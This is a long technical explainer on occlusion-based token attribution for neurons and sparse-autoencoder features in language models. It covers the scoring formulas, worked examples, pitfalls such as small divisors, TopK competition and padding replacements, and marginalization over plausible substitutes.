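# Occlusion-based token attribution for neurons and features in language models

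## What a unit's activation is and what the method asks

Occlusion-based token attribution finds which words of a prompt produced a particular response inside a language model. An investigator picks one internal quantity of the model, runs the model on the prompt and records the quantity's value. The investigator then deletes or replaces one word, runs the model again and records how much the value changed. Repeating this for each word in turn gives every word a score, which is high if removing the word makes the value drop sharply and zero if removing it changes nothing.

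The technique belongs to interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. It requires only the ability to run a model many times and read one of its internal values. Researchers first applied versions of it to ordinary classifiers and to images, before today's language models existed.

### Tokens, layers and units

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding, and from then on computes only with vectors, one for each position in the text. In GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use because it takes little computing power to run, each vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and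 adds it to them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

Almost all current language models are transformers, in which each layer consists of an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between positions. In a model that writes text from left to right, attention is causal, meaning that each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple function, called the activation function, to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

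A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer between those two matrices. Its activation is the value of that coordinate at one token position on one input, so a neuron has ten activations on a ten-token sentence. With causal attention, later tokens cannot affect the activation at an earlier one, so an investigator explaining the activation at the seventh token can ignore the eighth, ninth and tenth.

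Neurons are awkward to study one at a time, because many of them are polysemantic: they activate in several unrelated contexts. One hypothesis is that a model represents more properties than it has neurons, and that each property has a direction in the vector space instead of a neuron of its own. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover such directions with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, much smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active latents out of many. For a vector x from the language model it computes

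c = ReLU(Mx + b)  and  x̂ = Mᵀc,

where x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and training sets the matrix M and the vector b. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty α‖c‖₁, which grows with the sum of the entries of c and so pushes most of them to zero. Each latent is a feature, and the entry cᵢ is the activation of feature i at that position. "Unit" is a convenient word for either a neuron or a feature.

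Sparse autoencoders differ in their activation function. ReLU returns its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. JumpReLU returns its input when the input exceeds a threshold learned for each feature, and zero otherwise. TopK keeps the k largest feature values at a position and sets the rest to zero. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) list autoencoders of all three kinds, with ReLU for GPT-2 Small (24,576 features per layer), JumpReLU for Google's Gemma models and TopK for Llama 3.1.

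The choice of activation function matters for attribution. With ReLU or JumpReLU, a feature switches off only when its own input falls. With TopK, it can also drop to zero because removing a token has strengthened competing features. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that dips slightly below zero, so "off" is less definite for them than for a feature.

### Where a unit fires and what made it fire

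To find out what a unit responds to, researchers usually collect its top activating examples, the texts from a dataset on which its activation is among the highest. They print these texts with each token coloured by the unit's activation at that token, which requires only a single run of the model over each text. The colouring shows where the unit fires, but not which earlier tokens made it fire there.

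In the sentence "We sat on the river bank", a feature that responds to banks in the sense of land beside water might have an activation of 8 at "bank" and 0 at every other token. The display then colours "bank" and leaves "river" white. But if the same feature stays at 0 in "We sat in the savings bank", the word "bank" alone is not enough to activate the feature. If deleting "river" and running the model again lowers the activation at "bank" from 8 to 1, "river" has an occlusion score of 7, even though the display leaves it white.

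Attention causes this gap. The unit's activation at "bank" depends only on the vector at that position, but by the layer under study, attention has already added information from "river" to that vector. The vector at "river" has no information from "bank", because causal attention uses only the current and earlier tokens. Conversely, a coloured token may have no effect on the activation at another token. A feature for animal names activates on both animals in "the cat and the dog", but deleting "cat" may leave the activation at "dog" unchanged.

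Real features show the same pattern. Cunningham and colleagues found one feature that activates on the apostrophe in "I'll" and "we'll", and another that activates on the apostrophe in "don't" and "won't". A coloured display marks the apostrophe in both cases. When the apostrophe is its own token, the distinction must depend on the word before it, but the display may leave that word uncoloured.

An older example comes from a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and carries one state vector forward instead of using attention. In *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016) coloured the words of image captions by the activation of single hidden units. One unit, whose top contexts all contained several foods, rose modestly at "broccoli", fell over "on a", rose again at "plate" and "with", and peaked at "potatoes".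 They concluded that the unit responds to a second food when it follows a first. That may well be right, but the activations fit equally well with a unit that simply responds more strongly to "potatoes" than to "broccoli". Deleting "broccoli" and measuring the activation at "potatoes" again would distinguish the two explanations.

Automated descriptions have a related weakness. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each feature from sample texts that activate it, then scored the description by how well it predicted activations on other texts. They note that language models in this role sometimes struggle with patterns that centre on the previous or next token instead of the current one.

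### Removing a token or removing a unit

Ablation means removing part of a system to see what changes, and the interpretability literature uses the word for two kinds of experiment. Occlusion-based token attribution removes a token and measures the unit's activation, which tests what causes the unit to activate. The other kind removes the unit, by setting it to zero or subtracting its contribution from the residual stream, and measures the model's output to test what the unit does.

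Cunningham and colleagues study these directions separately in their case studies. For one of the apostrophe features, they first tabulated the tokens on which it activates. They then ablated the feature, which mainly lowered the logit (the model's raw score for a candidate next token) of "s", as in "let's". The ablation shows how the feature affects the model's predictions, but not which earlier words activated it.

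One also cannot infer a unit's effect from its cause. Cho and colleagues studied single-token features, which fire on one vocabulary item and its variants, so their trigger is about as certain as it can be. Deleting such a feature lowered its token's logit in 178 of the 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer they examined, but the size of the damage depended heavily on how the autoencoder was made. The models could easily do without features from Llama Scope, a published collection for the Llama models. When one of these was deleted, the token returned to within a factor of two of its former rank in 96 to 98 percent of cases.

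Removing inputs to measure their effect is called occlusion, token ablation, leave-one-out, omission or erasure. These terms don't specify what is measured after the removal, which is most often the model's output. Sarti's lecture *Attribution* introduces occlusion as the most basic set-up, with the example prompt "welcome back, ladies and". The model predicts "gentlemen", and the score of "ladies" is the drop in the probability of "gentlemen" when "ladies" is removed. *Week 7*, a page from the Bau Lab's interpretability course, defines token ablation in the same way, as p − pᵢ, where p is the output probability on the full input and pᵢ is the probability without token i. The page also recommends attribution for finding the inputs that activate a sparse-autoencoder feature, with "please" and "thank you" as likely triggers of a politeness feature. Applying the formula to a unit only requires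 replacing the output probability with the unit's activation.

### Origins in vision and in text

The practice of leaving out one input to see what it contributed predates deep learning's success. In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko explained a classifier's prediction for a single case by estimating the contribution of each input value. They estimated each contribution by leaving that value out. They explained only the prediction, not the classifier's internal workings.

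Occlusion was first applied to internal activations in image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and ran their network once for each position. Each time, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the summed activity of one feature map, a grid of the same detector's responses at every place in the image. They chose the fifth-layer map that had responded most strongly to the untouched photograph.

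In Zeiler and Fergus's picture of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face lowered both the map's activity and the probability of "pomeranian". In their other two pictures, different regions mattered to the map and the classifier, even though both measurements used the same picture and grey square. In a photograph of a car, the map responded to some lettering on the bodywork, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In a scene with several objects, the map responded to faces and the classifier depended on a dog, which Zeiler and Fergus explain by the classifier's use of many feature maps at once. An attribution for a model's output is therefore weak evidence about any one unit inside it, and the same caution applies to text.

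Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, developed an occlusion procedure for single units. For each unit, they selected the images that activated it most from a set of 200,000, an early use of top activating examples. They covered part of each image with an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels and moved the patch in steps of three pixels, producing about 5,000 altered copies per image. They mapped the change in the unit's activation at each patch position. They then centred the maps on where the unit had fired and averaged them to find the region of an image that the unit uses, called its empirical receptive field.

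In the last convolutional stage of a scene-recognition network, a unit could depend on a square of the image 195 pixels wide, but the region that actually affected it averaged 72 pixels wide. In the first stage, the two figures were close, at 19 and 17.8 pixels. Similarly, causal attention means that every earlier token can influence a unit in a language model, so an experiment is needed to find out which ones do.

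*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) classifies occlusion as an "input modification" method and describes such methods as measuring changes in intermediate layers as well as in the output.

Early work on text mostly measured effects on the model's output. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words, single dimensions of word vectors and hidden units, and measured each erasure's effect on the loss S = −log P, where P is the probability the model gives the correct label. Their importance score for a word is the relative change in this loss, (S without the word − S) / S, averaged over the examples that contain the word. (The formula in the paper reverses the numerator, but then no score could exceed 1, and "masterpiece" scores 104.) "Greatest" scored 9.5 in a sentiment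 classifier that reads sentences in both directions and 0.7 in a plain recurrent network.

Some scores were negative. Erasing "bonehead" from a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" cut the loss by 82 percent, because the classifier had treated the word as an insult. Scores for units can also be negative, since a token can lower a unit's activation and removing that token then raises it.

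Kádár and colleagues moved the reading inside a text model. Their omission score compares the network's state at the end of a sentence with the state after the same sentence minus one word:

omission(i, S) = 1 − cosine(h(S), h(S without word i)).

The importance of "black" in "the black dog is running" is the distance between the state for that sentence and the state for "the dog is running". They applied the score to a network with two pathways, one that predicts the features of a matching image and one that predicts the next word. The image pathway was sensitive mainly to nouns, less to adjectives and still less to verbs. The next-word pathway reacted to the omission of most kinds of word.

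This result concerns internal activity, but it describes the whole state vector rather than a single unit. Cosine distance doesn't show whether a unit's activation rose or fell, and deleting a word can change the state greatly while leaving a particular unit unchanged. For single units, Kádár and colleagues listed the contexts with the highest activations, a method they adapted from Zhou and colleagues' work on images. They did not delete words from those contexts to see which ones the activation depended on. Later tools for language models, including Neuron to Graph, do this, while other researchers estimate the effect from gradients without deleting anything.

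## How the score is computed, step by step

The investigator chooses a unit, a prompt, and a target position, which is the token position where they will read the unit's activation. This is usually the token where the unit fires most strongly. The investigator then replaces the earlier tokens one at a time, reads the activation at the target position after each replacement, and subtracts it from the original activation.

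### The algorithm and the two scores

In pseudocode, with x for the list of tokens, t for the target position and r for the replacement:

```
occlusion(model, unit, x, t, r):
    a = activation of unit at position t when model runs on x
    for k = 1, 2, ..., t - 1:
        y = copy of x with r in place of x[k]
        b = activation of unit at position t when model runs on y
        score[k] = a - b
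        drop[k]  = 1 - b / a      # skip if a is zero or close to it
    return score, drop
```

The loop stops at t − 1 because, with causal attention, tokens after the target cannot affect the activation there. A target at position t therefore takes t runs of the model, which is more than a gradient method needs. The choice of r affects the scores. If r is empty, the target token shifts to position t − 1, and the investigator has to read the activation there instead.

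Nothing in the procedure is random. The model computes the activation before the next word is sampled, so the same prompt gives the same activation each time, apart from rounding. Any difference between the original and swapped prompts beyond rounding error is therefore an effect of the swap, though it may not be an important one.

As a formula, write a(t, x) for the unit's activation at position t on prompt x, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the prompt with token k replaced. The occlusion score is

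s(k, t) = a(t, x) − a(t, x⁽ᵏ⁾),

and the relative drop is the same quantity as a fraction of the original activation:

d(k, t) = 1 − a(t, x⁽ᵏ⁾) / a(t, x) = s(k, t) / a(t, x).

A relative drop of 0 means that the swap changed nothing, and a relative drop of 1 means that it switched the unit off.

Captum, Meta's open-source library of attribution methods for PyTorch, includes this loop for single neurons. It runs the model once with every input present, then replaces inputs in turn and records the change in activation. It can run several altered prompts together to save time. By default, Captum replaces every number in the input separately, including each of the 768 in a GPT-2 Small embedding. To score whole tokens from their embeddings, the user has to supply a mask that groups each token's numbers so that Captum replaces them together. The user also has to specify a single position as well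 as a neuron. Given a range of positions, Captum scores the sum of the activations over that range, so a rise at one position can cancel a fall at another.

Each altered run also produces the unit's activation at every other position, so no extra runs are needed to build a matrix with a row for each replaced token and a column for each target position. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) computes this matrix as one step of Neuron to Graph, a tool that turns a neuron's top activating examples into a graph of the tokens on which the neuron fires and the context it needs. It uses the relative drop for the entries and a padding token as the replacement.

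For a prompt of n tokens, the complete matrix takes n + 1 runs. A six-token prompt has a matrix of 36 entries. Causal attention makes 15 of these zero, because the replaced token comes after the target. Another 15 measure the effect of replacing an earlier token on a later position, and the six on the diagonal measure the effect of replacing the target token itself.

### A worked example

Foote and colleagues graphed a neuron that fires on "except" when certain other tokens come before it. Suppose a similar, invented unit has an activation of 4.0 at "except" in the prompt "Everyone in the office came except", where each word is one token. Replacing each of the five earlier tokens in turn gives the following activations at "except".

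| Replaced token | Activation at "except" | Occlusion score | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 4.0 | | |
| Everyone | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.80 |
| in | 3.9 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| the | 4.2 | −0.2 | −0.05 |
| office | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| came | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

For "Everyone", the occlusion score is 4.0 − 0.8 = 3.2 and the relative drop is 1 − 0.8/4.0 = 0.80. The unit depends heavily on "Everyone", somewhat on "came", and hardly at all on "in". Both columns rank the tokens in the same order because the relative drop divides every score by the same positive number. The relative drop is useful only for comparing different prompts or setting a cutoff for which tokens count.

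The score for "the" is negative because the activation rose from 4.0 to 4.2 when the token was replaced. The vector at "except" may contain information from "the" that lowers the activation through the unit's weights. Attention to "the" may also have reduced attention to "Everyone", because an attention head's weights on the current and earlier positions add up to one. Or "the" may have been irrelevant and the replacement itself may have raised the activation. The score of −0.2 doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but trying a different replacement would help to check the third.

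Each occlusion score comes from a separate comparison in which the other four tokens are present, so the scores need not add up to the original activation. Here they add up to 3.2 + 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 4.5, which is more than the activation of 4.0, and the relative drops add up to 1.125. If occluding either of two tokens reduced the activation to zero, each would score the full 4.0. The relative drop of 0.8 for "Everyone" therefore doesn't mean that this token is responsible for 80 percent of the activation.

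If the unit is a feature with a ReLU activation function, the total of 4.5 also rules out the possibility that each token contributes a fixed amount to the activation regardless of the others. If each did, replacing all five together would lower the activation from 4.0 to −0.5, but a ReLU's output can't go below zero. A total of exactly 4.0 would not have shown that the contributions are fixed, because scores that are too high can cancel scores that are too low.

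### An inverted formula in the literature

In *N2G*, Foote and colleagues print the relative drop as above, with the altered activation over the original one. In a longer paper from the same year, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, give the ratio the other way up. Equation 3 there is, in the notation used here,

1 − a(t, x) / a(t, x⁽ᵏ⁾).

The explanation below the equation fits the earlier formula: a token provides necessary context if replacing it with padding greatly lowers the activation.

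The two versions rank the tokens in nearly opposite orders. By equation 3, "Everyone" would score 1 − 4.0/0.8 = −4, the lowest value in the example, and "came" would score −0.33. The highest score, about 0.05, would go to "the", the only token whose replacement raised the unit's activation. A token whose replacement reduced the activation to zero would have no score, because the denominator would be zero.

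The equation is almost certainly a misprint. In the same paper, Foote and colleagues examine a neuron in layer 4 (the fifth of six, counting from zero) that depends on the token "idae", the ending of animal family names such as Gekkonidae (geckos). They plot the neuron's activation as they remove more and more of the preceding text, alongside the importance of each token. Both curves spike where "idae" occurs. With the ratio upside down, importance would have dipped there.

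The slip still matters to anyone who writes new code from the paper. *N2G* keeps a context token in the graph if its importance exceeds 0.75, which in the worked example would keep "Everyone" and discard the rest. Applied to equation 3, the same cutoff would keep only tokens whose replacement more than quadrupled the activation, so the graphs would list the wrong words but still look plausible.

### Small original activations

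Dividing the drop in activation by the original activation makes scores comparable across prompts. A drop of 1.0 is most of an activation of 1.2 but a small fraction of an activation of 40. The division becomes a problem when the original activation is near zero.

Suppose the same unit has an activation of 0.05 on another prompt, and replacing a word raises it to 0.25. The occlusion score is −0.2, the same as for "the" in the example. The relative drop is 1 − 0.25/0.05 = −4, eighty times as large as the −0.05 for "the". This one value would dominate an average over prompts, even though the unit was practically off in both runs.

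For units whose activations can't be negative, the relative drop is at most 1 but has no lower limit. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, which can output slightly negative values, and dividing by a negative original activation gives the relative drop the wrong sign. For example, if occlusion lowers the activation from −0.10 to −0.15, the occlusion score is 0.05, but the relative drop is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) notes that most sparse-autoencoder features are exactly zero on any given input. The relative drop is undefined when the feature is zero, so most columns of a feature's matrix of relative drops are empty. The occlusion score is still defined in those columns, and a negative value there means that replacing a token switched the feature on.

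Li and colleagues' scores for erased words show the effect of a small divisor. They divide the change in a classifier's loss when a word is erased by the original loss. Because the loss cannot fall below zero, no score can be lower than −1, but there is no upper limit. In the classifier that gave "masterpiece" its 104, the lowest score they list is −0.90. If erasing a word lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.50, the loss rises from 0.010 to 0.693 and the score is 68. A fall from 0.60 to 0.11 is just as large in probability and raises the loss by more, from 0.51 to 2.21, yet the score is only 3.3. A word's score may therefore be high partly because the classifier gave the correct label a very high probability in the sentences where the word appears.

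The simplest precaution is to calculate relative drops only where the unit clearly fires. In *N2G*, Foote and colleagues divide each activation by the neuron's largest activation in the training data, and build graphs only for target tokens where the result exceeds 0.5. They chose this threshold by experiment, and it also keeps the divisor in the relative drop well away from zero.

One could also divide the occlusion score itself by the unit's maximum. If the unit in the example reaches 8.0 at most, "Everyone" scores 3.2/8.0 = 0.4, and the troublesome change from 0.05 to 0.25 scores −0.025. This scale is stable, but it measures something slightly different, the size of the change relative to the unit's full range.

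With many texts, a change in activation can be measured against the natural spread of the activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes an experiment that does the reverse of occlusion, inserting a feature's most activating tokens into texts that contain no reasoning. Relative change would be a poor measure there because the feature may well be off in the original texts. The experiment instead uses Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two average activations by their standard deviation, and counts a value below 0.2 as negligible. This requires a set of texts with and without the inserted tokens, so it can't be used on a single prompt.

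### Replacing the target token itself

The pseudocode leaves out the target token, "except". Extending the loop by one step to replace it would probably produce the largest score in the table, but that score would have a different meaning from the others.

Replacing "Everyone" measures how much the unit's response to "except" depends on that earlier word. If "except" itself is replaced with padding, the score measures the unit's response to a padding token in that context. The token's own embedding enters the vector at the target position without passing through attention, so the activation of any unit tied to particular words is likely to collapse. This would confirm that the unit fires on "except", which the investigator already knew from choosing that position as the target. Showing this score on the same colour scale as the others could make "Everyone" look minor.

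For this reason, Foote and colleagues handle the two questions separately. In their graphs, the target token is the starting node, and only the tokens before it have to pass the importance cutoff. To find out which other words could replace "except", an investigator can keep the context and try several words at the target, such as "but" or "and". *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* gives a rougher answer without a prompt, by scoring every token in the vocabulary on how closely its embedding aligns with the feature's encoder direction. This score is computed from the weights alone, so it does not account for context.

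### Reading before or after the activation function

A neuron or feature computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation, and the activation function turns this into the activation. The investigator can read either value in both runs, and the choice can give very different scores. Captum reads the chosen layer's output by default and has a setting to read its input instead.

Suppose a ReLU feature has a pre-activation of 2.0, so its activation is also 2.0. Replacing one token lowers the pre-activation to −0.5, and replacing another lowers it to −6.0. The activation is 0 in both cases, so each token has an occlusion score of 2.0 and a relative drop of 1. If the scores are computed from the pre-activation instead, they are 2.5 and 8.0. The second token has a much larger effect on the pre-activation, but the activation scores are equal because ReLU sets both negative values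 to zero.

The occlusion score can also miss a token's effect when the feature is already off. If replacing a token raises the pre-activation from −3.0 to −0.5, the activation stays at 0, so the score is 0. Computing the score from the pre-activation instead gives −2.5, a sign that the token was suppressing the feature.

JumpReLU can exaggerate a small change. A feature with a threshold of 1.0 and a pre-activation of 1.1 has an activation of 1.1. If a replacement lowers the pre-activation to 0.9, the activation drops to 0. The occlusion score is then 1.1 if measured after the activation function and 0.2 if measured before it. A token that barely affects the feature's input can therefore have a relative drop of 1 if the feature was just above its threshold.

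The activation is the right number for explaining why a unit was on, because it is what the rest of the model receives from a neuron and what the autoencoder uses from a feature. The pre-activation is better for comparing the strength of several tokens when occluding any one of them switches the unit off. Relative drops make little sense for the pre-activation, though, because the unit's bias shifts it up or down, so it has no natural zero. In the ReLU case above, the first token's relative drop before the activation function would be 1 − (−0.5)/2.0 = 1.25.

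### When other features rise

Among the autoencoders described so far, only those with TopK make features compete. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, define the feature values as

z = TopK(W(x − b)),

where W and b come from training. Whether a feature stays on therefore depends on where it ranks among all the others at that position.

A toy autoencoder with three features and k = 2 is enough to show the effect. Replacing a token raises feature C and leaves the other two exactly as they were:

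| Feature | Original, before TopK | Original, after | Altered, before TopK | Altered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| B | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 2.5 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Feature A has gone from 3.0 to zero, so its occlusion score is 3.0 and its relative drop is 1. These values make the token look essential to A, but A's pre-activation did not change. A left the top two only because C overtook it. A feature can also become active without any change in its pre-activation. If the replacement had instead lowered B from 5.0 to 2.0, C would have entered the top two with its original 2.5, and its occlusion score would have been −2.5.

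TopK forces every token to use exactly k features, which Gao and colleagues list as a limitation. When occlusion pushes one feature out of the top k, another takes its place. Features near the cutoff are the most easily displaced. With k = 32, which Gao and colleagues use in some experiments, the feature ranked 30th drops out if three others pass it, whereas the strongest feature would need 32 others to pass it. Displacement is therefore fairly unlikely in a feature's top activating examples and more likely where the feature activates weakly.

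To detect the problem, the investigator can record the feature's pre-activation and the cutoff (the k-th largest value) in both runs. If the pre-activation hardly changes while the cutoff rises past it, competition explains the drop. The investigator can also replace TopK with a fixed threshold after training, so that other features no longer affect whether this one is on. Gao and colleagues tried this to let the number of active features vary from token to token. The autoencoder reconstructed its input as well as with TopK as long as the average number of active features stayed below the k used in training, and less well above it.

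A neuron's activation can also fall because another neuron's input rises. Foote and colleagues tested Neuron to Graph on a model with the SoLU activation function, which lowers activations when many neurons in a layer fire at once. A softmax turns the layer's pre-activations into positive shares that add up to one, and SoLU multiplies each neuron's pre-activation by its share. In a toy layer of two neurons with pre-activations of 4 and 2, the first neuron's share is 0.88 and its value after SoLU is 3.52. If replacing a token raises the second neuron's pre-activation to 4, the shares become equal and the first neuron's value falls to 2.0, although its own pre-activation is still 4. This effect may explain some of the drops that Neuron to Graph measured on this model.

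Reading the pre-activation avoids this kind of competition but does not isolate a unit completely. Gao and colleagues rescale every vector to length 1 before it enters the autoencoder. Suppose that, before rescaling, a vector has a component of 3 along the direction a feature reads and a component of 4 along an unrelated direction. Its length is 5, so the feature receives 3/5 = 0.6. If replacing a token removes only the unrelated component, the length falls to 3 and the feature receives 3/3 = 1.0. The token's occlusion score is then 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 even before the activation function, although replacing the token did not change the component along the feature's direction. GPT-2 normalises each vector before its MLP blocks, so the same thing can happen to a neuron.

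## What stands in for the removed token

An occlusion score depends on how the investigator removes the token, and the same token may score highly with one method and near zero with another. The replacement r in the pseudocode can be nothing, a special symbol, a different word, or a vector that corresponds to no word. The investigator can also leave the text unchanged and stop the model from attending to the token.

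### The options

The simplest choice is to delete the token. Deleting "Everyone" turns "Everyone in the office came except" into "in the office came except". The model receives only real words, but they may no longer form a sentence. Every later token also moves one position earlier, and that shift alone can change the activation.

Replacing the removed token with a special symbol keeps the other tokens in place, but the model may not have learned a meaning for that symbol. BERT and RoBERTa learned to predict words hidden behind a mask token, so that token appeared often in their training. GPT-2 and the Llama models learned to predict the next token and have no mask token. Adding one would give them an input vector that never appeared in their training.

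A padding token may be unfamiliar to the model as a replacement. Padding brings several texts to the same length so that a model can process them together, and the software normally hides it from attention. BERT has a padding token but was not trained with one in the middle of a sentence. Llama 2 has none. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, users should add one, and the embedding layer then outputs zeros for it, so "padding" and "a zero embedding" can be the same replacement. For Llama 3.1, a Meta contributor, wukaixingxp (2024), proposed a token whose name marks it as padding for fine-tuning, so the base model may never have been trained on it in ordinary text.

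GPT-2 has no default padding token either. Hugging Face lists a single token, number 50256, for both the beginning and the end of a text, and programmers often use it as padding. In GPT-2's training data, this token separated unrelated documents. If it replaces "office" in the example, the model may treat "Everyone in the" as the end of another document. The activation at "except" could then fall even if "office" itself had no effect on the unit.

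An investigator can also overwrite the token's embedding directly. If the replacement is a vector of zeros, GPT-2 still adds a position vector and rescales the sum, so its first layer receives a full-sized vector made from the position alone. The mean of all the embeddings keeps what they have in common, but it doesn't correspond to any actual token.

The remaining replacements are real words. A token drawn at random from the vocabulary is one the model was trained on, but it usually makes no sense in context, as in "Everyone in the velocity came except", and its effect varies from draw to draw. A second language model can supply words that fit, such as "Everybody" or "Nobody" in place of "Everyone".

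### Lost information or a strange input

If replacing a word with padding lowers a unit's activation from 4.0 to 0, the unit may depend on that word, or the padding may have disturbed the model enough to switch the unit off regardless. The second possibility is called the out-of-distribution problem. The altered prompt is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may not reflect normal behaviour.

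Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, give the example of a sentiment classifier that assigns "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890. Replacing it with "a" lowers it only to 0.977, even though the resulting sentence is ungrammatical. The comma has almost nothing to do with the sentiment, so most of the drop to 0.890 comes from the padding token. Kim and colleagues point out that neural networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, which makes unimportant tokens look important.

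This evidence concerns a classifier's output. A strange input may well raise a single unit's activation instead of lowering it. But investigators usually start from top activating examples, where the activation is already close to its maximum, so any disturbance is more likely to lower it than raise it. A simple check is to score words that should not matter, such as "the" and "in". If padding over them also cuts the activation sharply, the padding itself is probably causing the drop.

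Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the replacement unambiguously caused the drop, since the model is fixed and nothing else changed. They object instead that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, whereas the model's response to a symbol absent from training depends on accidents such as the random initial weights.

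If a BERT classifier is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, replacing the only word with a mask token gives the same input every time. Every importance score then compares the prediction for a real word with the same prediction for the mask token, which the classifier was never trained to get right. Occlusion scores for a neuron or feature have the same problem. Two copies of a model that learned the same things from text could respond differently to an untrained padding token, and their occlusion scores would then differ too.

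### Averaging over plausible words

One remedy is to replace the token with many plausible words and average the results. For a unit, the marginalized score is the original activation minus the average activation over the substitutes, weighted by their probabilities:

m(k, t) = a(t, x) − Σ p(w) · a(t, x with w in place of token k),

where the sum runs over the candidate words w and p(w) is the probability that a language model gives to w at that place, having seen the rest of the text.

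This example uses the same imaginary feature for banks beside water, now with the prompt "They walked to the river bank". The table gives its activation at "bank" for different words before it.

| In place of "river" | Probability | Activation at "bank" |
|---|---|---|
| river (original) | | 4.0 |
| padding token | | 0 |
| canal | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| savings | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With padding, the occlusion score is 4.0 − 0 = 4.0. With the two substitutes, the average activation is 0.6 × 3.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 2.5, so the marginalized score is 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5.

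The score of 4.0 means that the feature is off when a padding token stands before "bank", but it doesn't show whether the absence of "river" or the presence of padding was responsible. The score of 1.5 means that "river" raises the activation by 1.5 above the level expected from the rest of the sentence alone. This score is lower mainly because "canal" activates the feature nearly as strongly. The relative drops are 1 and 0.375, so *N2G*'s cutoff of 0.75 would keep "river" with padding and discard it with substitutes.

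In the table, "canal" keeps the feature on and "savings" nearly switches it off, but the average hides this difference. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) therefore also computes the standard deviation over the substitutes. Here it is about 1.2, a sign that the choice of word at this position matters a good deal. The standard deviation does not depend on the original word, so it describes the position in the sentence and not "river".

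Harbecke and Alt developed the averaged score for classifiers, using the class probability in place of the activation in the formula above. They argue that deletion can measure a model's reaction to bad grammar instead of to the missing word. A classifier that treated every ungrammatical sentence as negative would rate "It's a masterpiece." as positive and "It's a ." as negative. Every word whose removal broke the grammar of a positive review would then seem important, while no word in a negative review would.

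They used BERT to draw 100 substitutes for each word and tested the score on RoBERTa classifiers. In the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", BERT replaced "forced" with "familiar" nine times, which left the probability of a negative review at 1, and with "warm" four times, which lowered it to 0.0007. "Forced" therefore scored highly. It did not score highly when it was simply deleted, presumably because the rest of the review is still plainly negative.

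Across whole datasets, the averaged scores had a correlation with deletion scores of 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for film-review sentiment and 0.25 for judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Replacing words with a BERT-style unknown-word token gave similar correlations (0.58, 0.47 and 0.21). The grammaticality task is a special case because deleting a word often changes the correct answer. These correlations show that the choice of replacement changes the scores, but not which scores are better. Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that no general test of explanations exists.

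Kim and colleagues independently proposed nearly the same method, called input marginalization. They also took the probabilities from BERT but measured the change in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of in the probability p. On film reviews, words that annotators had marked as neutral scored 0.053 on average with marginalization and 0.175 with padding. Of the words marked as positive, 72 percent were among the ten highest-scoring tokens with marginalization and 64 percent with padding. These results moderately support the method, though a classifier doesn't necessarily rely on the words that people find emotional.

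### What the second model brings in

When a token is replaced with plausible substitutes, its score depends on the model that supplies them. Kim and colleagues tested several sources of substitute probabilities on the same classifier. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability, which amounts to averaging over random tokens, did not produce sensible scores. Using each word's overall frequency was only slightly better. With BERT's probabilities, the right words stood out, but "film" and "movie" also received scores of 0.256 and 0.631. After further training on film reviews, BERT predicted these words more accurately and their scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321.

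A little algebra explains much of this. The candidates normally include the original word itself. If the second model gives it probability q, and the other candidates leave an average activation of b, then

m(k, t) = a − [q·a + (1 − q)·b] = (1 − q)(a − b).

The more predictable a word is, the closer its score gets to zero. In the bank example, a − b is 1.5. If the second model gave "river" a probability of 0.5 and split the rest between "canal" and "savings" in the same proportion as before, the score would halve to 0.75. A model given "Gekkon" just before the gap would probably assign "idae" a probability near 1, so the marginalized score would be close to zero even for the neuron that depends on that ending. Leaving the original word out of the candidates and rescaling the other probabilities avoids this.

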